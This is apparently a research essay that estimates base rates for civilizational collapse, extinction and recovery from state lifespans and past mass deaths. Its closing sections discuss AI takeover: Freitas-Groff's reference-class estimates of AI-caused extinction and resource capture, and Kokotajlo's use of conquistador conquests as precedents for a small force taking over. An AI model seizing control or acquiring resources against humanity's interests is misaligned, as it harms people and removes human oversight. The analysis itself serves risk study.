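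Some aging is more likely than none, because the largest study found it and the smaller ones could not rule it out. The cause is unknown. Kemp suggests growing inequality, conflict within the elite and damage to the environment, while Scheffer thinks that older states may become less flexible. Kemp and Scheffer, who co-wrote the largest study, disagree about what protects a state. Resource reports Scheffer's view that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances, whereas Kemp told an interviewer, in NZCity's *Why do societies collapse and what does it mean for us?* (2025), that democracy and inclusive institutions seem to help states last.

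### The chance of ending within a century

If the hazard is constant, a mean lifetime of τ years gives a chance of 1 − e^(−100/τ) of ending within any century:

| Group | Mean lifetime | Chance of ending within a century | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empires, Arbesman | 220 years | 37% | Measured rate |
| Empires, Ciliberti | about 300 years | 28% | Measured rate |
| States, Kemp | 326 years | 26% | Measured rate |
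| Mega-empires, Kemp | 155 years | 48% | Measured rate |
| Humanity, natural extinction | Unknown | at most 0.12% | Upper limit |

The first four figures are averages over young and old states. If Scheffer and his co-authors are right, the chance of ending was lower for a new state and higher for one more than two centuries old. Assuming exponential lifetimes, the standard error of the mean is about 34 years for the sample of 41 and about 23 years for the sample of 168, so chance could account for part of the gap between 220 and 300 years.

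The chance that an empire would end within a century is about 230 to 310 times the upper limit on the chance of natural extinction. The first figure is a measured rate and the second is only an upper limit, so the true ratio could be much higher.

The two figures also describe different things. If a hundred states exist at once, with a mean lifetime of 300 years, one of them will end every three years on average while humanity carries on. We cannot tell from these datasets whether the rate for single states is any guide to a worldwide collapse.

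### What MOROS counts as an end

Many states have ended without any disaster. The best source on this is *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), because its method is public and Kemp is frank about its limits. It covers more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties around 3100 BCE to 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that impose rules on the people of a territory and take resources from them by coercion.

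Kemp and a colleague, Oscar Rousham, started with three surveys by Taagepera, the Seshat databank, a four-volume encyclopedia of empires, and the Correlates of War Project, which covers states since 1815. They removed duplicates, checked most of the entries against other literature, and added 22 more, mostly Chinese dynasties and Korean kingdoms. To qualify, a polity had to have institutions that could govern without relying on one ruler's charisma, and it had to rule more than one city continuously. Kemp also considered how much experts agreed that it was a state.

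The dates reflect rough agreement among historians, who seldom explain what they mean by the end of a state, rather than a measurable threshold such as the loss of half its territory. Some dates stand for processes that took decades, such as 1177 BCE for the gradual fall of the Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean. The Byzantine Empire could have ended in 1453, when the Ottomans took Constantinople, or in 1204, when crusaders sacked the city and divided the empire. Some would choose the seventh century, when it lost much of its land to the Islamic caliphates. Where credible sources disagree, MOROS includes both the earliest and the latest date.

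Kemp says a termination in the dataset can be a full collapse of political, economic and social institutions, a loss of independence, a coup, a new dynasty or a change in the form of government. Rome's change from a republic to an empire counts as one termination, though most Romans went on living much as before. So does the end of Mycenaean Greece, where people lost their government, writing system and monumental buildings, and the population fell.

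Kemp also excluded 30 polities because he could not date them reliably or could not tell whether they were states. They include the Maya, the Indus Valley Civilization, Minoan Crete and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which all feature often in popular books about collapse.

Elam, an ancient power in what is now Iran, shows how much such decisions matter. It lasted about 1,000 years in Arbesman's list and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's, and Kemp excludes it. Arbesman treats Rome and Byzantium as two empires that lasted 400 and 350 years. Ciliberti treats them as one that lasted more than a millennium, yet counts every Chinese dynasty separately. These choices can double or triple the lifetime of a single empire, so the difference between mean lifetimes of 220 and 300 years is not surprising.

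A stricter version of MOROS excludes some of the milder endings. It counts a state as ended only if it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years, roughly a generation, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which hosts the dataset. A coup doesn't count if the country stays independent. Poland's loss of sovereignty from 1795 to 1918 would count as an end, but the German occupation during the Second World War would not. The rule makes the dates more consistent but doesn't separate collapse from conquest, because an invader can take over a prosperous country and leave its cities, farms and courts working.

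Kemp has not published the share of terminations that were collapses, which is needed to calculate the rate of collapse. CSER warns that the dataset does not distinguish collapses from simple losses of sovereignty or changes of elite, and lists making that distinction as work for a future version. In his 2025 book, Kemp writes that most states did not end in societal collapse, which he defines as the rapid and lasting breakdown of government, economy and population together. He told NZCity that it is "surprisingly rare" for all of a state's systems to fail at once.

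*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of farming states in Europe, Asia and Africa. In the model, a state collapses from within when its elite outgrows the positions available to it. About 30 percent of the simulated states ended this way, and neighbors annexed the rest. The largest empires all collapsed from within, because few rivals were strong enough to conquer them. These proportions follow from the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real states.

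The missing figure, the share of endings that are collapses, makes a large difference. If a state has a 28 percent chance of ending within a century and 30 percent of endings are collapses, as in the simulation, its chance of ending in collapse is about 8.5 percent. If only 10 percent of endings are collapses, the chance is about 3 percent. Even 3 percent is far above the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction, though far below the 28 to 37 percent that the lifespan studies imply for endings of every kind.

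### State death since 1816

Scheffer and his co-authors left out the most recent states, partly because many still exist and so have no end date. They also thought modern states behave differently. Scheffer told Resource that technology and international trade may have made states more stable, and that nobody knows whether the 200-year pattern still holds.

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal studied this later period in *State Death* and writes that nearly half of the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist. If exactly half had disappeared at a constant rate over the roughly 190 years between 1816 and the book's publication, each state would have had about a 31 percent chance of ending per century. That is within the range for ancient empires.

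But the rate has varied. Before 1945, states regularly conquered and absorbed one another. Countries caught between two rivals were in particular danger, because each rival feared that the other would seize the territory first. Since 1945, violent state death has become very rare. An article reposted as *what's the difference?* (2022) names North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 as a probable exception. It also quotes Fazal's finding that voluntary unions and breakups now far outnumber violent deaths. States ended without collapsing when East and West Germany united by choice, when North and South Yemen did the same, and when Czechoslovakia divided peacefully.

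Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld since the Second World War. Other researchers have questioned how much the norm explains. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke tests Fazal's explanation on sovereign states and on breakaway territories and rebel governments that other countries don't recognize. According to a summary of the book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the norm seems to have lowered death rates more for these unrecognized territories than for sovereign states. This result fits poorly with Fazal's account, since a norm against conquest should protect recognized states most clearly.

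States also still collapse, as Somalia and Afghanistan did recently. Kemp observes that such collapses now tend to be short because other countries quickly help set up a new government. Part of the change since 1945 is therefore that countries spend less time without a state.

The rate that applies to a state today depends on why violent state deaths became rare. Fazal warns that if the cause is a norm against conquest that depends on American power, conquest could become common again once that power or the will to use it declines. In that case, the older rate of around 30 percent a century could be a better guide than the record since 1945. If trade or nuclear weapons deter conquest instead, it could stay rare even if the norm weakens.

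## Do fallen states show how likely a worldwide collapse is?

In the past, a state or empire had roughly a one-in-three chance of ending within a century. For such an ending to lead to an unrecoverable worldwide collapse, the state would have to collapse rather than just change hands, the collapse would have to spread to the rest of the world, and people would have to never rebuild.

The evidence gets weaker as the question moves from the end of individual states to worldwide collapse, and then to recovery from one. Historians can study hundreds of states that ended, although nobody has published what share of them collapsed. No collapse has spread worldwide, so researchers can only set upper limits on how often that might happen. People have rebuilt after many regional collapses, but always while other societies were still standing.

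### The Late Bronze Age

Around 1200 BCE, several rich states in the eastern Mediterranean fell within a few decades. They had traded with each other for centuries and depended on distant mines for the copper and tin in their bronze. The Hittite Empire, in what is now Turkey, broke up. Attackers destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit, and its people never returned. In Greece, the Mycenaean palaces burned and people stopped writing. Researchers have blamed drought, earthquakes, invaders and broken trade routes, and many now think that several of these happened together.

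Greece collapsed, and so did some of its trading partners, which makes this one of the best historical examples of linked states falling together. But the damage was regional. Egypt lost territory and power but survived. Assyria recovered, and the Phoenician cities on the coast of modern Lebanon later built a larger trading network than before. In China, the Shang dynasty was unaffected.

The Greeks began writing again about four centuries later, with an alphabet they adapted from the Phoenicians. They could do this because the Phoenicians still had theirs. Survivors of a worldwide collapse would have no such neighbors to learn from, so regional recoveries are weaker evidence about worldwide ones than they first appear. But Mycenaean writing was easy to lose because only a few palace scribes used it, mostly for accounts, whereas survivors today would find printed books in almost every town.

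### What people lose when a state falls

Many archaeologists think "collapse" exaggerates what happened in such cases. Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, who edited *Questioning Collapse* (2009), argue that societies usually adapt and reorganize instead of disappearing. The Maya abandoned many of their great cities more than a thousand years ago, but millions of people still speak Mayan languages. Guy Middleton, in *Understanding Collapse* (2017), similarly distinguishes the end of a state from the end of its people. After the Greek palaces burned, nearby villagers still farmed and spoke Greek.

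Part of this dispute is about definitions. Roman's *Theories and Models* gives the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. By that standard Mycenaean Greece collapsed, even if some villagers lived as well as before. If collapse instead means the disappearance of a whole people, there have been very few in history.

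Some people may even have gained when states fell. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp finds that the fall of a "Goliath", his term for a large society built on a collection of hierarchies, has often been better for the general population than for the richest 1 percent. Farmers who no longer had to pay taxes or serve in an army could keep more of what they grew. Kemp argues that people in western Europe grew taller and healthier after Rome fell, and the notes to his interview in The Great Simplification's *The Past and Future of Societal Collapse* list a study of height and health in Roman and post-Roman Gaul. The notes also cover living standards after the Black Death, when labor became scarce, but the evidence for lasting gains in that case is mixed. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from collapse, mentions a claim that the plague left survivors with up to twice their previous resources,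 but also a study by the economist Gregory Clark which found that the gains disappeared within a century.

These findings make state terminations a poor base rate for catastrophe. If many terminations did ordinary people little harm, the figure of one in three per century is mostly a rate of much milder events. But the findings are less reassuring about a collapse today. Most of Rome's subjects were farmers who could feed themselves without an empire, whereas someone in a modern city needs a working power grid, water system and supply chain to eat.

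### Do states fall together?

Suppose that the world consists of ten blocs, each with a 30 percent chance of collapsing within a century. If each bloc's fate is independent of the others, the chance that all ten collapse in the same century is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Now add a single shock that would bring down all ten together, such as a very large nuclear war, and give it a 2 percent chance per century. The chance of a worldwide collapse becomes 2 percent, more than 3,000 times higher.

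A historian who studied the blocs one at a time would probably not notice the difference, because the shock raises each bloc's chance of collapse only from 30 percent to 31.4 percent. With records of 300 states, the standard error on that estimate would be about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the change. Even a worldwide risk of 30 percent would fit the same records if the blocs always survived or collapsed together. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the chance of a worldwide collapse from the lifespans of single states.

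The true chance could also be lower than independence implies. Many states ended because a neighbor annexed them, which requires the neighbor to survive. Annexation can't end every state at once, so it can't cause a worldwide collapse, however common it is.

The likelihood of a worldwide collapse therefore depends on how often a single cause brings down many states. If a shock that threatened the whole world had a 2 percent chance of occurring each century, the probability of none in the 50 centuries since the first states would be about 36 percent. A 2 percent risk is well below the 5,000-year limit of about 4.5 percent a century.

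### Is the modern world a single system?

The best case for applying the history of fallen states to the whole world is that the world's societies are no longer separate. Kemp describes them as one global Goliath, and expects its collapse to last longer and do more damage than any before. He points out that rulers who once fought for their thrones with swords or muskets might now use nuclear weapons. People have also become more specialized, and few could go back to farming or foraging as easily as their ancestors did.

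If the world is one Goliath, the lifespans of earlier Goliaths may apply to it directly. States in Kemp's data had a 26 percent chance of ending within a century. If 10 to 30 percent of endings are true collapses, the chance of a worldwide collapse would be about 3 to 8 percent a century.

This calculation takes the comparison too far. The global economy has no dynasty to overthrow and no neighbor to invade it, so some of the most common ways that states end do not apply. It also has nearly 200 governments, and some could keep running after others failed. Kemp's argument gives good reason to expect that a worldwide collapse would be severe, but it is a poor way to estimate the probability of one.

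Trade and foreign aid also protect people. A country with a failed harvest can import food, and other governments now help restore collapsed states, which is how Kemp explains why recent collapses have been short. Interdependence probably makes small disasters easier to survive and very large ones worse, because the countries that would normally help would need help themselves. We can't tell from past collapses how large a disaster would have to be before trade and aid stopped protecting people.

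Defenders of the modern system can also cite the number of states that have ended without a worldwide collapse, but that number is weak evidence about today's world. If there have been 400 such endings, the highest plausible chance that any one of them sets off a worldwide collapse is about 0.6 percent, counting a chance as plausible if its relative likelihood is at least 0.1. Most of those states, however, fell when a farmer on another continent could not have been affected, whereas a shipping failure in one ocean can now empty shops on the other side of the world.

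The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that even severe climate change would bring down civilization everywhere. In a passage from *What We Owe the Future*, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that farming and outdoor work would suffer most in the tropics, while richer countries would adapt and warming would open up frozen land further north. He calls the harm to poorer countries a colossal injustice, but finds it hard to see how it could lead directly to the collapse of civilization.

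His argument works if the damage stays where the heat is worst. If famine in the tropics led to a war between nuclear powers, the temperate countries would not be safe. MacAskill's word "directly" allows for this, so he and Kemp may disagree more about how far a regional disaster would spread than about the climate.

### What past mass deaths show

Mass deaths are better evidence about shared shocks than state terminations, because an epidemic or a world war can hit many states at once. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each by the world's population when the event began. Since 1500, 11 events have killed at least 1 percent of humanity within a decade, so the historical rate of such events is about 2 percent a year.

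Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists all 11. Six were famines, mostly in India and China. Three were epidemics: the influenza of 1918 and two outbreaks in sixteenth-century Mexico. The other two were the world wars. The deadliest was the Second World War, which killed 3.1 percent of humanity.

Steinhardt estimates that events that kill 10 percent of humanity occur at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year. He gets this rate from a fitted curve on which an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare. No event since 1500 has come close to killing 10 percent of humanity, but two earlier ones on his list killed more than that. The Plague of Justinian killed about 15 percent in the 540s, and the Black Death killed about 27 percent in the 1340s and 1350s. Two events in roughly 2,000 years is a rate of about 0.1 percent a year, half the rate from the curve. With so few cases, either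 figure could be right.

The death tolls are also uncertain. Steinhardt notes that recorded catastrophes become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This is true even of famines, which better farming should have made rarer, so the older records probably have gaps. The rate of catastrophes has fallen since the 1950s. Among events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, he counts nine famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second. He thinks the improvement in food production will probably last, but is less confident about peace between the great powers.

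None of the 11 events since 1500 led to a worldwide collapse. The formula that medical researchers use for trials in which no patient suffers harm also works here. At a relative likelihood of 0.1, the highest plausible chance that such an event causes a worldwide collapse is

1 − 0.1^(1/11) ≈ 19%

For deadlier events there are fewer cases, and the limit weakens:

| Share of humanity killed | Known cases | Cases that led to worldwide collapse | Highest plausible chance of collapse per event |
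|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% within a decade | 11 since 1500 | 0 | 19% |
| At least 10% within a decade | 2 in about 2,000 years | 0 | 68% |
| At least 50% within a decade | None in recorded history | 0 | No limit |

We therefore have the least historical evidence about the events most likely to bring down civilization. Steinhardt does mention the eruption of Toba, which may have killed 97 percent of humans, but people then were foragers and had no cities or states.

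Experts disagree about how many deaths a modern economy could withstand. One told Rodriguez that some specialists expect the economy to collapse if 40 percent of people die or stop working. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, thinks total collapse becomes likely at a death toll of 50 percent or lower, because modern supply chains sacrifice robustness for efficiency. Rodriguez is more optimistic. If half the world's population died, about four billion people would remain, and she expects they would keep power, water and industrial farming going in at least some regions. Most of the experts she interviewed agreed, provided the disaster did not also wreck infrastructure or the climate.

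Steinhardt also asks what allows a cause of death to reach the whole world. He finds that it must either begin on a huge scale, as a volcanic winter does, or spread, as germs do by copying themselves and armies do by coordinating. He worries about AI because it could both copy itself and coordinate. He expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance, over 25 years, of an event that kills a tenth of humanity, though the added 10 points are his personal judgment.

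### Could the survivors die out?

Even a worldwide collapse would leave survivors at first, and humanity's future would depend on whether they could feed themselves. Rodriguez has written the most detailed analysis of this question. The careers organization 80,000 Hours suggests that nobody may have spent longer on it, in its introduction to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. But she calls her work a first step, and reports spending only 5 to 10 hours on whether people could live without modern food, water and power, and one or two on the violence that might follow.

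Rodriguez defines a collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems for more than six months. She then asks how likely it is that humanity would die out within about a generation:

| Share killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
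| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

In her view, extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She thinks 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, but groups that small would be vulnerable to a bad harvest or a storm.

She is optimistic partly because survivors could use what the dead left behind. Stored food and other supplies would last billions of people only a few months to a year, and she expects terrible violence over them. A smaller population could live on them for up to a decade and use that time to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. If even a small fraction of them kept their land, seeds and tools, more than 50 million people could feed themselves without industry.

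The Franklin Expedition is evidence on the other side. Its more than 100 men were fit and well supplied, but they died in a region of the Arctic where the Inuit lived successfully. Modern survivors without local knowledge could fail in the same way. Rodriguez replies that they would have books, and she found that a popular survival guide covers nearly all the techniques such explorers lacked. Someone who has read how to hunt seals may still be unable to do it, but most survivors would not have to live in the Arctic.

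She also calculates how pessimistic someone must be to expect extinction. Suppose that 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 people and the same 99 percent, the chance rises to 45 percent, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that such large groups would be so likely to fail.

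Like the calculation with ten blocs, this one assumes that the groups' fates are independent. A drought might kill one group and spare the next, but a long worldwide winter or a disease that persisted in animals could threaten all of them. If there were a 5 percent chance of a problem that no group could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 percent, no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that her method underestimates the risk when the groups' fates are linked.

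On nuclear winter, she replies that the effects would be uneven. In the models she cites for a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. She expects farming to remain possible in places such as Australia and New Zealand. That makes extinction unlikely even after a very bad war, but the argument doesn't apply to an enemy that looks for survivors.

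If Rodriguez is right, few collapses would end in extinction, so humanity's long survival is only weak evidence about how often collapses happen.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

A population of subsistence farmers could survive for thousands of years without regaining industry. Rodriguez examined this possibility in a second piece, which she drafted between 2019 and 2020. She posted it more than two years later, with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong.

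She is confident that people would farm again. After the last ice age, people in several separate regions began farming within a few thousand years of each other, so farming probably doesn't take unusual luck to develop once the climate is stable. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think the Roman Empire or Song China came close to industrializing. Others think Britain's success needed a rare combination of coal, high wages, institutions and scientific culture. British industry also spread so quickly that no other society had time to industrialize independently, so we can't tell from this one case how likely industrialization is.

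Rodriguez therefore tries two assumptions. If the timing of the Industrial Revolution was typical, a farming society would take about 10,000 years to industrialize. If it came so early that only one farming society in ten would industrialize that soon, the average wait would be about 90,000 years. She judges that books, machines and scrap metal would let survivors industrialize 3 to 90 times faster. This shortens the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years on the first assumption, and to between 1,000 and 33,000 years on the second. She calls the size of this speed-up very speculative.

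The next question is whether a natural disaster would kill the survivors first. If rebuilding takes T years on average, natural extinction takes E years on average, and both have a constant hazard rate, then the chance that people rebuild in time is

E/(E + T)

This formula reproduces Rodriguez's results to within a few percentage points. She used extinction rates of 1 in 14,000 and 1 in 870,000 a year, both of which come from the survival record. The middle column adds the limit of 1 in 87,000:

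| Average time to rebuild | Extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 33,000 years | 30% | 73% | 96% |
| 300,000 years | 4.5% | 22% | 74% |

The low figures on the left overstate the danger from nature, because 1 in 14,000 is an upper limit on the extinction rate, not an estimate. But a small, scattered population might be easier to wipe out than the one that produced the record, so the survivors' true extinction rate could be higher than the record suggests.

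A more serious problem is that the formula assumes people will eventually rebuild if they survive long enough. It leaves out permanent obstacles to rebuilding, which are what would make a collapse unrecoverable. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic for this reason, though she has not published a revised probability. She now worries most about extreme global warming, which could last for hundreds of thousands of years and make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

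A shortage of fuel is one possible obstacle to recovery. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95 percent if survivors can still reach coal near the surface, and roughly 90 percent if earlier generations have burned it. He counts this as one reason to stop burning fossil fuels now, according to a review of his book (Clover, 2022, *William MacAskill*). Dartnell thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult. Rodriguez is more hopeful, because charcoal, hydropower, wind and solar power could meet much of a new society's needs.

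Haydn Belfield's chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse* reaches a similar conclusion to MacAskill's. By Belfield's own summary, the chapter finds both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely. He gave this summary in a comment under the transcript of *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, a Happier World video based on MacAskill's chapter about collapse.

Even if an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, the risk is worth comparing with the others. If a worldwide collapse had a 2 percent chance in a century, as in the example of the ten blocs, MacAskill's estimates of a 90 and 95 percent chance of recovery would imply a 0.1 to 0.2 percent chance of an unrecoverable one. This is about the same as the upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. But no one has observed a recovery from a worldwide collapse, so his estimates are informed judgments that we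 can't check against any record.

### What if civilization collapses more than once?

Most estimates of recovery give only the chance that people regain industry. By then they could also build nuclear weapons again, or soon would be able to, and could cause another collapse. Humanity's long-term potential depends on whether some later civilization finally becomes safe, perhaps by controlling its most dangerous technologies or by settling other planets.

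Let r be the chance that people rebuild after a collapse, and c the chance that a rebuilt civilization collapses again before it becomes safe. If neither changes from one attempt to the next, then the chance of ever becoming safe after a first collapse is

r(1 − c)/(1 − rc)

With r at 90 percent and c at 50 percent, the chance of success is about 82 percent. The chance of failing in the end is therefore about 18 percent, compared with a 10 percent chance of failing to rebuild once. If c were only 5 percent, the chance of success would be almost 90 percent, so the possibility of further collapses would barely lower it.

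The chance of rebuilding might also fall with each collapse, because every civilization uses the easiest resources first. If r started at 90 percent and dropped by 20 percentage points after each further collapse, while c stayed at 50 percent, the chance of success would be about 65 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real ones.

Coal is the clearest example of a resource that people can use only once. Phosphorus, which crops need, is more disputed. Some people expect it to run out after two or three rebuilt civilizations, since much of it washes from fields into the sea. Rodriguez finds that a shortage won't limit farming for at least the next several centuries, but a long series of collapses could last much longer than that. Metals are less of a problem, because survivors could melt down the scrap in abandoned cities instead of mining ore. A later civilization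 might be more careful with dangerous technology if its people knew what had destroyed the last one. In that case, c would fall with each attempt, which would partly make up for the lost resources.

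## What happened when a more capable group or species met a weaker one?

When a state collapses, much of its power disappears. After the Mycenaean palaces burned, nobody in Greece could tax or command as many people as the palace rulers had. In permanent disempowerment, power instead passes from people to AI systems. The lifespans of states are a poor guide to disempowerment because they don't show who gained power or what happened to the people afterwards.

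Cases where a more capable newcomer met existing inhabitants are a closer match for AI disempowerment. Humans reached continents full of large animals that had never seen them, and Europeans reached the Americas. For each case, we can ask whether the newcomer took control, whether the weaker side survived, and whether it ever regained its independence.

### Six reference classes for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff made what he believed was the first attempt to turn such comparisons into probabilities. He estimated both the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of humanity's resources that AI captures. He used that share as a rough guide to how much of the future's value AI systems will determine.

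He used six reference classes. These are his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI, with an arithmetic mean followed by a geometric mean:

| Reference class | What he counts | Chance of human extinction | Share of resources captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species that died out, and land and other resources that humans took over | 6.7% or 0.5% | 6% or 0.01% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0.005% or 0.0004% | – |
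| Governments and companies | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | – | 20% or 29% |
| Earlier inventions | Inventions that could have seemed deadly or world-changing | 3.9% or 2.8% | 14% or 9% |
| AI systems so far | Reported accidents, and work that machines could do | 0.07% or 0.14% | 31% or 56% |
| Product defects | Problems with cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% or 0.06% | – |
| All classes together | Weighted averages | 3.8% or 0.03% | 16% or 26% |

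The two kinds of mean often differ widely. The largest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each estimate to odds, multiplies the odds together and takes the root, so very small estimates pull the result down. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50, 6.25 and 0.11 percent is about 19 percent, but the geometric mean is about 4 percent. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

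His weights are partly a matter of judgment. He starts by weighting estimates equally, then gives less weight to those that largely repeat one another, and makes exceptions where he finds a comparison especially convincing. He gives the most weight to newly capable species, the next most to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes.

The figures for inventions show how he handles a class in which the event has never happened. If n inventions might have caused extinction and none did, he puts the chance for the next one at

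1/(2 + 2n)

One of his counts implies nine kinds of threatening invention, which gives 5 percent. Nine harmless cases rule out only very high rates. If each had carried a 40 percent chance of extinction, humanity would have had about a 1 percent chance of surviving them all. He thinks 5 percent is probably too high, because the formula leaves out everything else people know about how hard humanity is to kill.

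Freitas-Groff concludes that reasonable starting estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03 percent and 4 percent. For AI control of human resources, his estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, with means of about 16 and 26 percent. He expects the total existential risk to fall between the two ranges.

The 26 percent geometric mean for the first fifty years is probably a mistake, because the same method gives only 3.3 percent for AI's whole lifetime. Each of the four classes behind the lifetime figure has a value at least as high as its fifty-year value, so with the same weights the fifty-year mean can't be higher than 3.3 percent. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error, since 2.6 percent would fit. The 31 percent for AI's share of the economy is also wrong, because all seven estimates behind it are above 50 percent. Correcting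 it would somewhat raise the overall arithmetic mean of 16 percent.

These errors don't overturn his main finding that AI control looks more likely than extinction. The arithmetic mean is still at least 16 percent for control, against 4 percent for extinction, and the geometric means would be 2.6 percent and 0.03 percent.

### The large animals that met humans

About half of all species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out between 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, shortly after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff accepts the more common view that people were the main cause, though some researchers have blamed the climate. He therefore takes 50 percent as one estimate of the chance that a species dies out when a far more capable one appears.

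But humans are not the only intelligent animals. Gorillas and chimpanzees are intelligent too, and as far as he knows neither has ever driven another species to extinction. He therefore also spreads the damage over all eight living species of great ape, including humans:

50% ÷ 8 ≈ 6.3%

If he spreads it over about 450 species of primate instead, the result is 0.11 percent. He repeats the calculation for other groups of animals, and for genera, which are groups of closely related species:

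| Animals lost | Humans alone | Average per great ape | Average per primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammal species | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Every figure in the table comes from the effects of one species, yet the highest is almost 2,000 times the lowest. Most of that difference is between columns. The average per great ape is the right figure if AI is like a great ape picked at random, which would usually do other species little harm. The column for humans alone is the better guide if AI surpasses people as far as people surpass the other apes.

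Intelligence doesn't always bring dominance. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a collection from the research group AI Impacts, points out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's similar remark that chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

Humans may have become dominant because they could share knowledge and build on it over generations, rather than because of individual intelligence. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists this as an objection to the comparison with AI. The objection is not very reassuring, because AI systems may have the same advantage. They learn from the knowledge people have written down and can copy what they learn to one another.

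Mammoths died out partly because people hunted them for food, which AI systems don't need. Freitas-Groff replies to this objection that hunting is just one way for a species to expand without regard for its neighbors. An AI system trying to acquire land or energy could harm people without being hostile to them.

How quickly the newcomer arrives also seems to matter. Humans evolved in Africa and spread early into Eurasia, where large animals had time to adapt to them. There, 11 to 26 percent of megafauna died out. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent did. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the fear that AI might improve too quickly for people to respond, though many species died out even where humans arrived slowly.

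All these losses took thousands of years. To get a figure for AI's first fifty years, he gives half the weight to AI transforming the world as slowly as a biological species, with almost no effect in that time. He gives the other half to measuring time by computation, in which case AI could have its full effect within fifty years. How quickly AI would transform the world is one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

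### The Neanderthals

A reader commenting on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that humans facing AI are more like Neanderthals than mammoths. Neanderthals were closely related to modern humans, lived in similar places and needed similar food, so the two competed directly. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe.

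Freitas-Groff looked into the idea but left it out because the evidence was too uncertain. From what he read, climate change caused most extinctions of other human species, and some populations merged with *Homo sapiens* through interbreeding, which he does not count as extinction. He thought *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of the about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals. The evidence on *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia, was even weaker. One in 18 is about 6 percent, close to his estimates for other animals.

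That figure is probably too low because many of the 18 species it counts died out before they could have met *Homo sapiens*. At least four other kinds of human were still alive when *Homo sapiens* began its main spread out of Africa: Neanderthals, Denisovans, *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis*. Counting only these four, the rate is 25 percent if *Homo sapiens* caused one of the extinctions and 50 percent if it caused two.

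None of the four exists today as a separate population, though many living people carry a little Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA. Nobody knows how many of the four would have survived without competition from *Homo sapiens*. Their disappearance is a reason to take the danger seriously, but four cases with disputed causes are a poor basis for a precise estimate of the risk.

### How small forces conquered empires

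Conquests of humans by other humans are much better documented. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo examines three from the early sixteenth century to test the assumption that an AI system would need to be stronger than the rest of the world before it could take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlán, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. He returned in 1521 and took the city with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

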